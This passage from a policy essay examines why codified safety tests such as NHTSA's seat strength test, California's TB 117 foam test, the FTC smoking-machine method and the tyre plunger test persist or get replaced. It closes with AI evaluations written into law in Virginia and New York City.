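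The mandated rules may also be unrepresentative. Congress tends to order rules that an agency has not been writing on its own, so mandated rules are probably slower than average. GAO describes one exception, a rule requiring seat belts in motor coaches, which NHTSA had made a priority before Congress asked for it. The agency had already done most of the research and finished only about four months late.

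### Whether procedure is to blame

Legal scholars use the word ossification for the idea that procedural and judicial demands have made agencies slow or unwilling to write rules. The best-known case comes from *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and Harfst's history of NHTSA. The agency issued most of its standards in its first years and then turned increasingly to recalls, a shift Mashaw and Harfst blamed largely on the courts. The agency could defend a recall by showing that a particular model was defective, and judges generally accepted its evidence, whereas defending a rule required it to justify predictions about cars not yet built.

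The history is persuasive about the 1970s, but it covers only one agency, and the early burst of standards makes the later slowdown look sharper. Congress had given the new agency until the end of January 1967 to issue its first standards and had told it to base them on existing ones, so it could copy in a few months what it would later have had to research.

In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Jason Yackee and Susan Yackee measured the time from proposal to final rule for 2,718 rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. If stricter procedure had slowed rulemaking in the 1970s, rules issued from 1976 on should have taken much longer than earlier ones, but the difference was fairly small. Most rules took less than a year and the vast majority less than two, so the Yackees called the evidence for a serious or widespread problem "mixed and relatively weak".

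Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objected to how the Yackees measured duration, which rules they sampled and which periods they compared. The Yackees started counting at the proposal, although much of the work comes earlier. Wagner, Barnes and Peters had found that ninety air pollution rules at the Environmental Protection Agency took an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Pierce applied that ratio to the Yackees' rules and concluded that most had taken up to six or eight years. He also pointed out that courts had been adding to the burden of rulemaking since the 1960s, and that the Supreme Court had lightened it somewhat in 1973 and 1978. Comparing the years before and after 1975 would therefore show little.

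Pierce's calculation of duration is less convincing than it looks. It starts from the two years within which nearly all the Interior rules were finished. If it started from the one year that was enough for most of them, the same ratio would give about three years and eight months. The ratio may not apply to Interior's rules at all, since toxic air pollution is an unusually contentious subject.

The objection to the sample is stronger, but it greatly narrows the ossification thesis. Pierce accepts that agencies can issue uncontroversial rules quickly, and applies the thesis only to high-stakes rules, of which there are roughly a hundred a year. Pierce also concedes that the studies of those rules cover too few cases to be statistically reliable.

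Another problem with the Yackees' method is that they timed only rules that an agency had finished. If an agency proposes a change and drops it after five or fifteen years, the change never enters the data. The cases that matter most for entrenchment are therefore the most likely to be missing.

The narrow version of ossification does not fit codified tests very well either. The child-seat bench rule was cheap, so by Pierce's account it should have gone through quickly. When GAO asked NHTSA officials what had affected the pace of five mandated rulemakings, they cited agency or administration priorities in four cases, technical complexity in three, a shortage of staff or money in two, and the review process and the number of public comments in one each.

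This seems to count against the view that procedure is the main obstacle, though officials were explaining their own delays, and one cause may hide another. For example, agencies do some of their research because a court might ask for it, and an official could reasonably describe that work as technical complexity. But priorities came first among the causes officials gave, and changing the procedure will not make an agency care about a test it considers unimportant.

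### Fifty-nine years of the seat strength test

Standard 207, the federal rule on car seats, began as a private standard. In November 1963 SAE recommended that a seat back withstand a rearward turning force of 4,250 inch-pounds, measured about the points where the seat frame meets its adjusters. The federal rule of February 1967 required 3,300 inch-pounds, or 373 newton-metres, measured about the hip of a seated person. The agency did not explain why it changed the number or the pivot.

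In the test, a technician applies a steady horizontal force to the top of the seat frame, and the seat back must hold. If the force acts half a metre above the hip, it must reach about 750 newtons, roughly the weight of a 76 kg man. The test uses no dummy and simulates no crash. SAE changed its own figure to match in 1968, and NHTSA notes that neither requirement has changed since, so automatic updating would have left the test the same.

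In 1969 Derwyn Severy, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a seat-back strength requirement of 100,000 inch-pounds, thirty times the legal requirement. The seat back could tilt no more than 10 degrees. Severy had calculated the strength needed to hold an average man in a very severe rear-end crash.

In February 1974 Carl Nash of the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned NHTSA for a crash test of seats, and the agency proposed one the next month. A moving barrier would strike the car from behind with a dummy in the seat, and the seat back could lean no further than 45 degrees. NHTSA also paid the University of New Mexico to compare rigid and yielding seats in sled tests with cadavers, but the results were inconclusive. In 1978 the agency listed the proposal as a low priority and invited comments on its plans, but received none. It dropped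 the proposal in 1979.

Kenneth Saczalski and Alan Cantor also petitioned NHTSA in 1989. Saczalski wanted seats to withstand 56,000 inch-pounds. Cantor wanted the agency to stop occupants from sliding up their seat backs in a crash, but suggested no test. NHTSA granted Saczalski's petition that July and Cantor's in February 1990. It then spent more than a decade on computer models, seat tests and sled runs.

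In November 2004 NHTSA ended its rulemaking on stronger seat backs. It could not show that they were needed, that they would reduce injuries, or that they would not make neck injuries worse. It did not conclude that the old standard was adequate, and it promised more research. Saczalski and Cantor petitioned again in 2014 and 2015. NHTSA did not answer either of them until July 2024, when it granted their requests in part.

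By then Congress had passed a 2021 law that gave NHTSA two years to publish an advance notice on updating the standard, but required a final rule only if the agency found that one would meet the usual legal criteria. The notice came in July 2024, about eight months late. In it, NHTSA asked whether to merge the seat and head restraint rules, and whether to replace the steady push with crash simulations at a low and a high speed. The agency also listed research still to be done, including work on dummies and on how their readings relate to real injuries.

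NHTSA amended Standard 207 in June 2026, but only to delete the school bus clause. It left the 1967 strength test unchanged.

### Stiff seats and yielding seats

Slow procedure is only one explanation for this history. The other is that researchers disagreed about what a good seat does.

In a rear-end crash, the seat pushes its occupant forward. A seat back that bends absorbs some of the energy and pushes less sharply on the neck, but if it bends too far, the occupant can slide up it, slip out from under the belt, and hit the back of the car or a child sitting there. A stiff seat back prevents this, but it may cause more whiplash and can throw the occupant forward on the rebound.

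The evidence on stiffer seats was mixed. The New Mexico researchers found that, without a head restraint, rigid seats worsened both whiplash in low-speed crashes and sliding. In 1997 Prasad and colleagues found that stiffer seats put higher loads on the neck and lower back. But Transport Canada sent NHTSA reports on 23 crashes in which seat backs had failed, and in 11 of them someone had been ejected. Because those reports covered only failures, they could not show how common failure was, and a 1990 study for NHTSA found that severe crashes made up only about 5% of rear impacts.

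The trade-off is hard because one kind of injury is much more common than the other. NHTSA estimates that rear impacts cause about 161,000 whiplash injuries a year, a very uncertain figure that depends on crash data from the 1980s. It estimates about 3,800 serious or worse injuries, counting only crashes where a vehicle had to be towed. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a stiffer seat prevented a quarter of the serious injuries and increased whiplash by 5%. The change would spare about 950 people a serious injury and give about 8,000 others whiplash, which is usually minor but can last. A regulator could reasonably want better numbers before choosing.

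A seat back can be strong without being stiff. Strength is the greatest force it can withstand, and stiffness is how little it moves under load, so a seat can bend gradually without collapsing. NHTSA used this idea in the 1970s for large school buses, whose seats must give way enough to absorb energy but hold together. Its rule sets limits on how force and movement relate. The agency could not simply have copied those limits for cars, because rear impacts are much gentler for passengers in a large bus, but it knew of a kind of test that did not require choosing between stiff and soft seats.

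A crash test with a dummy could also have measured both dangers at once, but laboratories mostly used dummies designed for frontal crashes, whose torso and pelvis do not bend realistically when a car is hit from behind. For low-speed crashes, that is now a weaker excuse, because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has rated seats since 2004 with a dummy built for rear impacts. Those ratings concern whiplash, however, while the petitioners were mainly worried about severe crashes.

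The scientific dispute explains the 2004 decision well, because NHTSA had done the research and the answer was unclear. It explains the 1979 decision less well, because the agency dropped that proposal to save its resources for rules with larger benefits. Low priority also prolonged the uncertainty, since it was mostly NHTSA that would pay for the evidence a new test needed. Still, the standard is not clearly entrenched. Although the 1967 test is almost useless, because ordinary seats far exceed it and the head restraint rule already requires more strength, nobody has yet shown that a particular replacement predicts injuries in severe crashes better.

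### Duties to review

One remedy is to require agencies to review old tests on a schedule. Under federal appliance law, the Department of Energy must review each of its tests at least every seven years and either amend the test or publish a decision not to.

The department has often missed deadlines under that law. In *Energy Efficiency* (2007), GAO found that the department had missed all 34 deadlines that had come due for setting energy limits, some by many years. In 2020 a group of states and environmental organisations sued over missed deadlines for about two dozen products, and in 2022 the department agreed to a court-enforceable timetable. These deadlines were mostly for limits, but the department generally has to settle a test before it can set a limit that relies on it. A duty to review rules probably works best when someone outside the agency has the money and legal standing to sue.

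Congress has considered something similar for cars. Covington describes a 2026 bill that would require NHTSA to review all its safety standards every four years. These reviews might catch tests that nobody has thought about for decades, but the seat test in Standard 207 was not one of them. In 1979 and again in 2004, NHTSA published its reasons for leaving that test alone, and a review every four years could have led it to do so a dozen more times.

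GAO recommended a more modest remedy. It found that NHTSA set milestones for the internal review of a draft rule but not for the earlier research and drafting, which take much of the time. NHTSA agreed to schedule those stages too. Setting a schedule costs little, but it does not give the agency more engineers. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) reports that the agency's staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

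### Faster procedures

A direct final rule lets an agency skip the proposal if nobody objects. The CPSC used one in 2026 to remove old requirements. It published the rule on 23 July, received no significant adverse comments, and announced on 21 September that the changes had taken effect. This took about two months, while NHTSA needed a year to delete its school bus clause through the ordinary process.

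CPSC could act quickly because hardly anybody had a reason to defend the rules it removed. These were an interim standard for bicycle helmets made between 1995 and 1999, a 1977 warning requirement for aerosols containing chlorofluorocarbons, and two requirements to send the agency copies of labels and instructions. If the agency had used the same procedure to replace the clothing flammability test, one serious objection from a mill would have stopped the change.

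In negotiated rulemaking, which is meant for contested rules, the agency forms a committee of makers, safety groups and other interested parties to agree on a text before it publishes a proposal. NHTSA has said that it wants to use this method, and in October 2026 it began doing so for headlights. It is too early to judge the result. An agreement might reduce later objections and lawsuits, and makers know things about costs that the agency does not. But a committee cannot fill gaps in the research, which were much of the problem with seat strength. The committee would also include companies whose products pass the present test, and might not include new firms with different designs.

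### What deregulation does to old tests

Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed in January 2025, requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one. So far, these actions have mostly applied to rules that had not yet taken effect and text that no longer did anything, rather than to bad old tests still in use.

In September 2025 the CPSC withdrew several proposals (Federal Register, 2025). One would have required table saws to limit the cut to 3.5 mm when a probe representing a finger approached the spinning blade at one metre per second. The Commission had started work on it in October 2011, published a proposal in 2017 and revised it in 2023. To revive it, the Commission will have to issue a new proposal. The others covered off-highway vehicles and aerosol dusters. None of the proposals would have replaced an older federal test, so withdrawing them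 did not entrench one.

On 3 June 2026 NHTSA published 14 final rules that deleted obsolete text from its standards and related regulations. Some removed requirements, for instance on roof strength, that newer versions had already replaced. Each rule counts as a deregulatory action under the order, so an agency can earn credit by deleting text that has no effect on any new car.

Delays have had more effect. NHTSA postponed a new requirement for seat belt reminders to September 2028, and it has proposed postponing a revised test for seat belt anchorages. Vehicles over 10,000 pounds would have until September 2030, three years later than planned, to meet the anchorage test procedure that NHTSA adopted in 2024. Truck makers had argued that their vehicles were too varied and long-lived for them to adapt in time. If NHTSA adopts the delay, deregulation will have kept the old test in force for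 longer.

Regulators sometimes loosen safety rules. In October 2026 CPSC decided that fuel additives are not "flammable liquid fuels" under the law on fuel containers, a change it expects to save businesses up to $10.7 billion over 30 years without weakening protection. The requirements for fuel containers stay the same, but fewer products have to meet them. NHTSA has proposed to exempt cars without manual controls from the rules on windscreen wipers and defrosting, and to stop requiring them to have a hand or foot brake control. The proposal is sensible because it drops requirements that assume a human driver but still requires these cars to stop within the same distance as any other.

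Agencies have a legal reason to be careful about changing requirements that still matter. In 1981 NHTSA repealed its rule on automatic seat belts and airbags, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the repeal because the agency had not adequately explained it. An agency therefore needs evidence and reasons to abolish a working test, much as it does to create one, though it can easily explain deleting an obsolete clause.

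In January 2026 NHTSA asked the public which of its standards had become "vestigial" and received nearly forty comments. Several pointed to brake and lighting requirements that newer technology had made pointless, and some of those may be removed. Replacing an old test with a better one is harder. Under the order behind the request, a replacement that raised manufacturers' costs would probably count as a new regulation, and the agency would have to find ten others to cut.

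## What got old tests replaced, and when keeping one is defensible

Regulators sometimes replace or abandon an old test that still matters. Three American cases are well documented: a flame test for furniture foam, a smoking-machine test for cigarettes, and a set of tyre tests. Each lasted more than 35 years, and its faults were on record long before regulators dropped it.

### A flame on bare foam

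In 1972 California passed a law requiring upholstered furniture sold in the state to be fire retardant. The state's home furnishings bureau carried it out through Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), which dates from 1975. Manufacturers had to test the parts of a sofa separately, and the uncovered foam had to withstand a small flame for 12 seconds. Most met this requirement with foam containing flame-retardant chemicals. According to *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?*, many made all their American furniture this way instead of running a separate line for California.

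In a real fire the cover fabric burns first, and the flames that reach the foam are much larger than the TB 117 test flame. The California Department of Consumer Affairs' *Initial Statement of Reasons*, written for the 2013 rulemaking, cites a National Bureau of Standards study that found no significant difference between untreated foam and foam made to pass TB 117. The bureau became NIST in 1988, so the finding was probably at least 25 years old by then. CPSC researchers had found much the same. They also found that lightly treated foam could make the damage from a smouldering cigarette worse. Cigarettes were the main danger, since 44 of the estimated 50 deaths a year in California from upholstered furniture fires were related to smoking.

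The companies that sold the chemicals benefited most from the test. In 2007, while the California legislature was considering a bill to ban some flame retardants, Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL formed a group called Citizens for Fire Safety. A consultant said the group spent $22 million fighting the bill that year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *American Chemistry Council lied about lobbying role on flame retardants, consultant says*. The group also paid $240,000 to a burn surgeon, who told legislators about babies killed in fires for lack of flame retardants. In 2012 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that this testimony was false.

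The state ordered the bureau to revise TB 117 in the same year, according to Specialty Fabrics Review. The new version, TB 117-2013, drops the open-flame test and tests only whether materials smoulder. The bureau adapted it from an ASTM method that had existed since the late 1990s and that 80–85% of American manufacturers already followed. Associations of furniture makers, retailers, and foam and textile producers had jointly recommended it. Manufacturers could switch from January 2014 and had to by January 2015, as Franken (2014) reported. The Vinyl Institute's *How Is California Lowering Furniture Fire Safety* objected to the loss of the open-flame test.

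Congress made the new test federal law in 2020, although CPSC staff had advised against relying on it. Their report, *The Feasibility, Benefits and Costs of Adopting TB 117-2013* (2016), concluded that the test gave inconsistent results and that small-scale tests of this kind had not predicted well how real furniture behaves under fabrics that smoulder easily. The clearest gain from the change was therefore that manufacturers no longer needed chemicals to pass, and it is doubtful that the change also prevents more fires.

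### A machine that smokes

In March 1966 the FTC told cigarette companies that it would generally not object if their advertisements stated tar and nicotine figures, provided they had measured them by the Cambridge Filter Method and made no health claims. It never required them to measure tar. By mid-1967 the FTC had a laboratory ready to run a modified version of the method, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 7*. The guidance was a safe harbour for advertising, not a regulation, and the method had no pass mark, so it is a codified test only in a loose sense.

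The machine takes a two-second puff of 35 ml once a minute until the cigarette has burned to a set length. A person who takes 55 ml puffs twice a minute draws about three times as much smoke each minute. Smokers of low-tar brands tend to puff harder or more often to get the nicotine they need, which researchers call compensation. In July 2008, when the FTC proposed withdrawing its guidance, it said manufacturers had changed their cigarettes over the years in ways that made compensation easier. Smokers could therefore take in far more tar than the advertised figure.

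The FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2008) describes fourteen years of attempts to address this. In 1994 the agency and Congressman Henry Waxman asked the National Cancer Institute to convene experts. In 1997 the FTC proposed changes to the method. Cigarette companies wanted to keep the old one, and public health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader review. That review, published in 2001, found no sign that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. The FTC did not act for another seven years, partly because it lacked the scientists to design a test and had repeatedly urged Congress to give the job to a health agency.

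The four largest American manufacturers opposed the withdrawal. They argued that smokers would be confused after forty years of the same figures and would lose their only common scale. Philip Morris predicted a new "tar derby", in which each company would choose its own method. Three of the companies added that Congress might soon hand cigarette testing to the FDA, which could mean two major changes in quick succession. They wanted the FTC to keep its guidance until a replacement was ready. The FTC answered that scientists had not agreed on a replacement and had set no date for doing so, and it ended the guidance on 26 November.

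Strictly, this test was not entrenched, because nobody had a better one. The FTC had to choose between a misleading number and no official number, and it chose to have none. A definition of entrenchment that only compares tests with each other misses cases like this, where people would be better off with no test.

### Tyres with a different structure

NHTSA issued its standard for car tyres, FMVSS 109, in 1967 and took most of it from a 1965 SAE recommended practice. At the time, more than 99% of American car tyres were bias-ply, with layers of cord that cross diagonally and make the sidewall stiff. In a radial tyre, the cords run straight across from edge to edge, under a belt that stiffens the tread. The sidewall can flex, so the tyre absorbs bumps that might snap the cords of a bias-ply tyre.

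FMVSS 109 included a strength test for that kind of break. A technician pushes a steel plunger slowly into the tread, and the tyre must absorb a set amount of energy before it gives way. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Tires* (2002), radials made up 99.1% of American car tyre production by 1999. Manufacturers reported no failures in nearly 19,000 strength tests on radials from 1996 to 1998. The standard also tested how firmly a tyre sits on its rim, how long it lasts under load, and how it copes with speeds of up to 85 mph. NHTSA thought none of these tests did much to distinguish good modern tyres from bad ones.

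In January 1999 the tyre industry's own trade association, the Rubber Manufacturers Association, and five other petitioners asked NHTSA to replace the standard with one that would apply a single high-speed test to most radials. NHTSA granted the petition that June, but was still discussing a common standard with other governments when Firestone recalled large numbers of tyres in 2000. That November, Congress responded by passing the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which gave NHTSA until June 2002 to revise its tyre standards. The agency finished about a year late, and the new standard, FMVSS 139, applied from September 2007.

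The industry did fight over how strict the new tests should be. NHTSA first proposed tests that about a third of existing tyres would have failed, and estimated that they would cost $282 million a year and save 27 lives. Manufacturers replied that the agency had underestimated the costs. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Tires* (2003) adopted milder tests that would require changes to only 5–11% of tyres, cost between $3.6 million and $31.6 million a year, and save between one and four lives.

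NHTSA planned to replace the plunger test with one that simulates hitting a pothole or kerb, but kept it after trials cast doubt on the substitute. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Tires* (2019), the manufacturers' association asked NHTSA in 2011 to change the test and in 2017 to abolish it. On some low-profile tyres the plunger hits the metal rim before it reaches the required energy, so laboratories have to use specially made rims. In March 2026 MEMA (2026), a trade association of vehicle suppliers, was still asking NHTSA to drop the test.

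### The three cases and the five mechanisms

| Mechanism | Furniture foam, 1975–2013 | Cigarettes, 1967–2008 | Tyres, 1967–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | No: the state bureau wrote the test | Weak: the guidance named one method, which the FTC could modify | Weak: NHTSA copied an SAE text into its own rule |
| Comparability | No evidence | Yes: manufacturers wanted to keep one scale | No evidence |
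| Switching costs | Small: most makers already met the new test | Small | Yes, but mostly the cost of a stricter rule |
| Legal protection | No evidence | Yes, for claims in advertising | Weak, as for other vehicle standards |
| Slow rulemaking | No: the new test was ready within two years of the order | No: withdrawal took under five months | Yes |

No mechanism has a clear "yes" in all three columns, so a test can last for decades without any particular one. The furniture test had hardly any of these mechanisms and lasted 38 years.

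The table cannot show how often each mechanism keeps a test in force, because all three of its tests were replaced or withdrawn. The mechanisms may be strongest for tests that never changed. All three tests also left long paper trails because they became scandals, while regulators replace other tests with little publicity, as the CPSC does with its crib standards.

Outside pressure came before each change: newspaper reports in California, the Firestone recalls, and a 2006 court ruling that cigarette companies had knowingly marketed "light" brands deceptively. But that pressure is partly why these cases became famous, so they are weak evidence that scandal ends entrenchment. Testing that would also require counting the scandals after which nothing changed. The car seat strength standard, which has drawn petitions since 1974, may be one such case.

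### Whether firms keep tests in place

A rival explanation is that old tests survive mainly because the firms that profit from them work to keep them, using the legal mechanisms as tools. These firms have a lot at stake, while the people the tests fail to protect are scattered and mostly unaware of the problem. Companies bring up comparability or switching costs only when that helps them. On this view, reforming the procedure would achieve little, because the firms would find another argument.

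The cigarette companies fit this account closely. They told the FTC that consumers needed a uniform scale. But in a statement published with the notice, FTC commissioner Jon Leibowitz pointed to company research from decades earlier, never shown to the FTC, indicating that lower machine readings did not mean smokers took in less smoke. He also quoted a 2008 brief in which Philip Morris told the Supreme Court that the FTC had required companies to disclose the figures, although the FTC had never done so. By arguing for continuity, the companies were also arguing to keep the government's name on numbers that helped sell cigarettes.

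The makers of flame retardants had a similar interest in TB 117. In a *Chicago Tribune* investigation of the industry, Callahan, Roe and Hawthorne reported that worldwide demand for the chemicals rose from 526 million pounds in 1983 to 3.4 billion in 2009, though these figures include uses other than furniture. Furniture makers did not sell the chemicals, and their associations backed the new test. The explanation predicts this difference between the two industries.

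However, the documented campaign opposed a ban on certain chemicals. It may plausibly have also kept California from rewriting the test before 2012, but the evidence for that is circumstantial.

Tyres are harder for the theory to explain. Manufacturers have wanted to drop the plunger test since at least 1999, when they proposed a standard that would have removed it for radials, but they have not succeeded. Industry support did not speed up the update to the child-seat test bench either. Industry influence better explains why the new tyre tests were much milder than the proposed ones.

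The cigarette case also suggests that an agency's legal tools matter in their own right. The four largest companies all opposed the FTC, but it ended their safe harbour in under five months because it could withdraw guidance without amending a regulation. When a test is written into a regulation, a company that wants to keep it usually needs only to cause delay. Under the 2008 children's product law, however, a revised standard takes effect unless the CPSC rejects it, so a crib maker that preferred the old test would have to persuade the agency to act within 90 days. The same amount of lobbying would probably achieve much less under that law.

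### The case for leaving a test alone

People without a financial interest can also have good reasons to resist change. Each of the four premises in their argument supports a narrower conclusion than keeping a test indefinitely.

*Results should be reproducible.* A rule is unfair if the same product passes in one laboratory and fails in another, and laboratories have had years to settle such differences with an old test. New tests are often less reproducible at first, as the CPSC staff found with TB 117-2013. But a reproducible result can still be wrong. The smoking machine gave uniform figures, as the FTC had intended, but they were poor guides to what smokers inhaled. Reproducibility is a reason to refine a new test before adopting it.

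*Firms need to plan their investments.* A tyre company that has just designed a range to meet one standard will lose money if the standard changes the next year, and it will invest less if this happens often. Advance notice solves most of this problem. NHTSA gave tyre makers about four years, citing the large design and production changes that some would have to make.

*Competitors should face the same test.* If an agency changes its test and exempts existing products, newcomers have to meet a standard that established firms escape. The "tar derby" that Philip Morris predicted would also have been unfair, since companies could have chosen whichever method made their brands look best. Fairness is a reason to have one test at a time and to move everyone on the same date, but it does not favour the old test over the new one. An old test can also treat firms unequally. Makers of low-profile tyres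 have trouble with the plunger test because of the shape of their product, even if the tyre is strong.

*The new test may be worse.* This is the most serious of the four. When NHTSA tried the proposed replacement for the plunger on 20 tyres, the equipment damaged the metal rim and left the tyre unharmed in four cases. The CPSC proposed its own small-scale furniture test in 2008, but staff found problems when they tested it further. Adopting either test immediately might well have been a mistake.

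Still, an agency has to weigh the risk that a new test does worse against the chance that it does better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that products passing the old test injure 100 people a year. A new test has a 70% chance of reducing this to 60 and a 30% chance of raising it to 120. The average is 78, so switching is the better bet. A two-year trial that revealed which outcome was coming would be better still in the long run, because the agency could then avoid the bad one. The risk of doing worse therefore justifies a trial with an end date. It is a weak reason to keep the plunger test for radials, because 19,000 radials passed that test without a failure, so it was keeping hardly any of them off the market.

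### Products that outgrow a test

All four premises assume that the old test is no worse than it used to be. In *The Regulation of Technological Innovation*, Brannigan, a lawyer and emeritus professor of fire protection engineering, argues that a test can become worse even if its wording stays the same. Brannigan uses the term "innovation risk" for the possibility that a new product will meet a rule's technical requirements and still pose a danger that the rule's writers never considered. One example is the recumbent bicycle, which meets the usual definition of a bicycle but puts the rider so low that drivers may not see them.

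Brannigan describes four steps in this process. Regulators begin with a general picture of the problem, such as fires in tall buildings. They reduce it to a few variables, usually by agreement among interested parties. They then turn the variables into a laboratory procedure with a clear result. Finally, people treat the result as a property of the product, so that "it passed this test" becomes "it is safe". Regulators seldom publish the assumptions behind the first two steps, so it is hard to check years later whether a new material fits them.

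Tests therefore need both verification and validation. Verification establishes that a test correctly measures its intended variable. Validation establishes that the variable still matters to the hazard, and Brannigan thinks it has to continue for as long as the test is in use. In China, for instance, laboratories estimated the protein in milk by measuring nitrogen. Fraudsters added melamine, a chemical that contains nitrogen, and the milk passed. The laboratories had measured the nitrogen correctly, but it no longer indicated how much protein was in the milk.

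The cigarette case is the closest to this, since new designs helped smokers take in more than the machine measured. Radial tyres passed the plunger test because they were better, but the standard then stopped detecting the failures that remained. With foam, the test changed the product. *Reconciling chemical flame retardant exposure and fire risk in domestic furniture*, a study of Britain's strict 1988 furniture rules, notes that retardants cost much more than the foam they protect, so manufacturers are unlikely to use more than they need to pass.

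Not all of Brannigan's examples involve innovation. In 1999 a fire that started in a truck carrying margarine and flour killed 39 people in the Mont Blanc tunnel. The rules classed margarine as low hazard because it is hard to ignite, but a full truckload holds about 900 gigajoules of energy, close to the 1,000 in a petrol tanker. Margarine was not a new product. The rule-makers had chosen the wrong variable, and a better test would have been just as useful when they wrote the rule.

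Replacing one fixed test with another does not remove innovation risk, because the next product may get round the new test. Brannigan proposes giving regulators the expertise and power to decide whether a test suits an unfamiliar product, but many codified tests are meant to make such decisions unnecessary. Under the European system for building materials, a product that passes the "single burning item" test, which uses a 30-kilowatt gas burner, can generally be sold in any member country without officials there reconsidering it. Anyone who thinks the test is unsuitable has to prove it and propose another.

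Brannigan wants to reverse that burden for unfamiliar materials that pass the test. This seems a reasonable compromise, because firms selling familiar products would keep their certainty while firms selling new ones would have to show that the test applies to their products. But it would create disputes about what counts as new, and a firm with an established product would have an incentive to call its rival's product unfamiliar.

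How long a regulator can defend keeping a test depends largely on how quickly the products change and whether anyone still compares its results with injuries. The mattress test, which has no proven alternative, is easier to defend than the tyre plunger test. The plunger test detects a kind of break that is rare in radial tyres, and NHTSA has known this since at least 2002.

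## AI evaluations already written into law

AI models change much faster than tyres or sofas, and most lawmakers who require AI evaluations have avoided specifying how to do them. A few have specified part of a test. Virginia's legislature named a testing programme and a pass mark, New York City set out a formula, and a Chinese standard sets the number of questions and the share of answers that must be acceptable. The European Union and California require developers to evaluate their models but let them choose the method.

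### Virginia's 98 percent

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying facial recognition software unless a statute expressly allowed it. The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) then allowed them and the State Police to use it for purposes such as identifying suspects and missing people. The state's purchasing division could approve only software that NIST had evaluated in its Face Recognition Vendor Test. The algorithm also needed "an accuracy score of at least 98 percent true positives" on at least one relevant set of photographs. Its performance could vary only minimally by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender, but the law set no numerical limit on the variation.

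A true positive is a correct match between two photographs of the same person. The true positive rate means little by itself, because software that declared every pair of faces a match would score 100%. The legislature set no limit on false matches, which can lead police to the wrong person. NIST partly makes up for this in its one-to-one tests by comparing algorithms at the same false match rate. For database searches, however, Virginia's purchasing division used a NIST measure that sets no minimum similarity score for candidates. It records how often the right person comes first in the results, but not how often the software offers a candidate when the right person is missing from the database.

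NIST has since renamed the programme, splitting the Vendor Test into a Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and a Face Analysis Technology Evaluation. The procedures for submitting software did not change, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. NIST updated its documents in August 2023, according to its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*. The statute kept the old name, which seems to have caused no trouble. Virginia State Police's *2022 Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report* (2024) cites results from the renamed programme, and the purchasing division was still using the old name in June 2025.

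The legislature had cited a continuing programme instead of a dated document, so NIST could change the photographs or the scoring without Virginia's approval. The citation worked like a dynamic reference for the test procedure. The 98% requirement was fixed, and only the legislature could lower it.

However, officials could make the requirement stricter. *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, a critique in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, had pointed out that an algorithm needed to reach 98% on only one dataset. Under the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), every approved algorithm had reached 98% on at least five of NIST's one-to-one datasets or three of its database searches.

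The directive approved specific versions of each algorithm and told police to confirm with the vendor that they were using an approved version. This was a sensible precaution because the State Police had reported that their vendor updated its algorithms automatically during routine maintenance, so a police force could have bought an approved version and ended up using an unapproved one.

Hardly any Virginia police forces used the permission. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported using facial recognition in 2023 or 2024. When the agency surveyed local and campus forces, 3 of the 154 in its analysis said they had used it. The others mostly cited a lack of money or staff, or said they had never considered it. The State Police stopped using their system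 in March 2024.

The 2022 act expired on 1 July 2026, and the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists it among the laws lapsing that year. As it stood on 17 July, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* again bars campus police from buying the software without the legislature's express permission. It does not specify a test.

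A codified test usually stays in law if the legislature does nothing, but one with an expiry date lapses, along with the permission that depended on it. Virginia is weak evidence that expiry dates would work elsewhere, because few police forces or vendors had much to lose when the test lapsed.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. An employer may use the software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published information about the result. Employers must also notify the people the software will assess.

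Under New York City's method, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". The calculation comes from federal hiring policy. In 1978 federal agencies adopted guidelines under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of discrimination. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) describes the city's method as consistent with those guidelines.

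Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 150 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for the whole sample (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*). If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women do, the women's ratio is 40/60, or 0.67.

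The city copied the calculation but not the four-fifths threshold. Under this law, an employer whose tool produces a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool after publishing the figure, although the figure might help someone suing for discrimination. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample.

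The city wrote the formula into its own rule, so a change to the federal guidelines would not alter it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can amend the rule through ordinary proposal and public comment, which was fairly quick the first time. According to Morgan Lewis' *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023), the department published proposals in September and December 2022 and the final rule in April 2023. Enforcement began that July. In July 2026, the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, on the city's rules website, still listed the 2023 rule as the adopted version.

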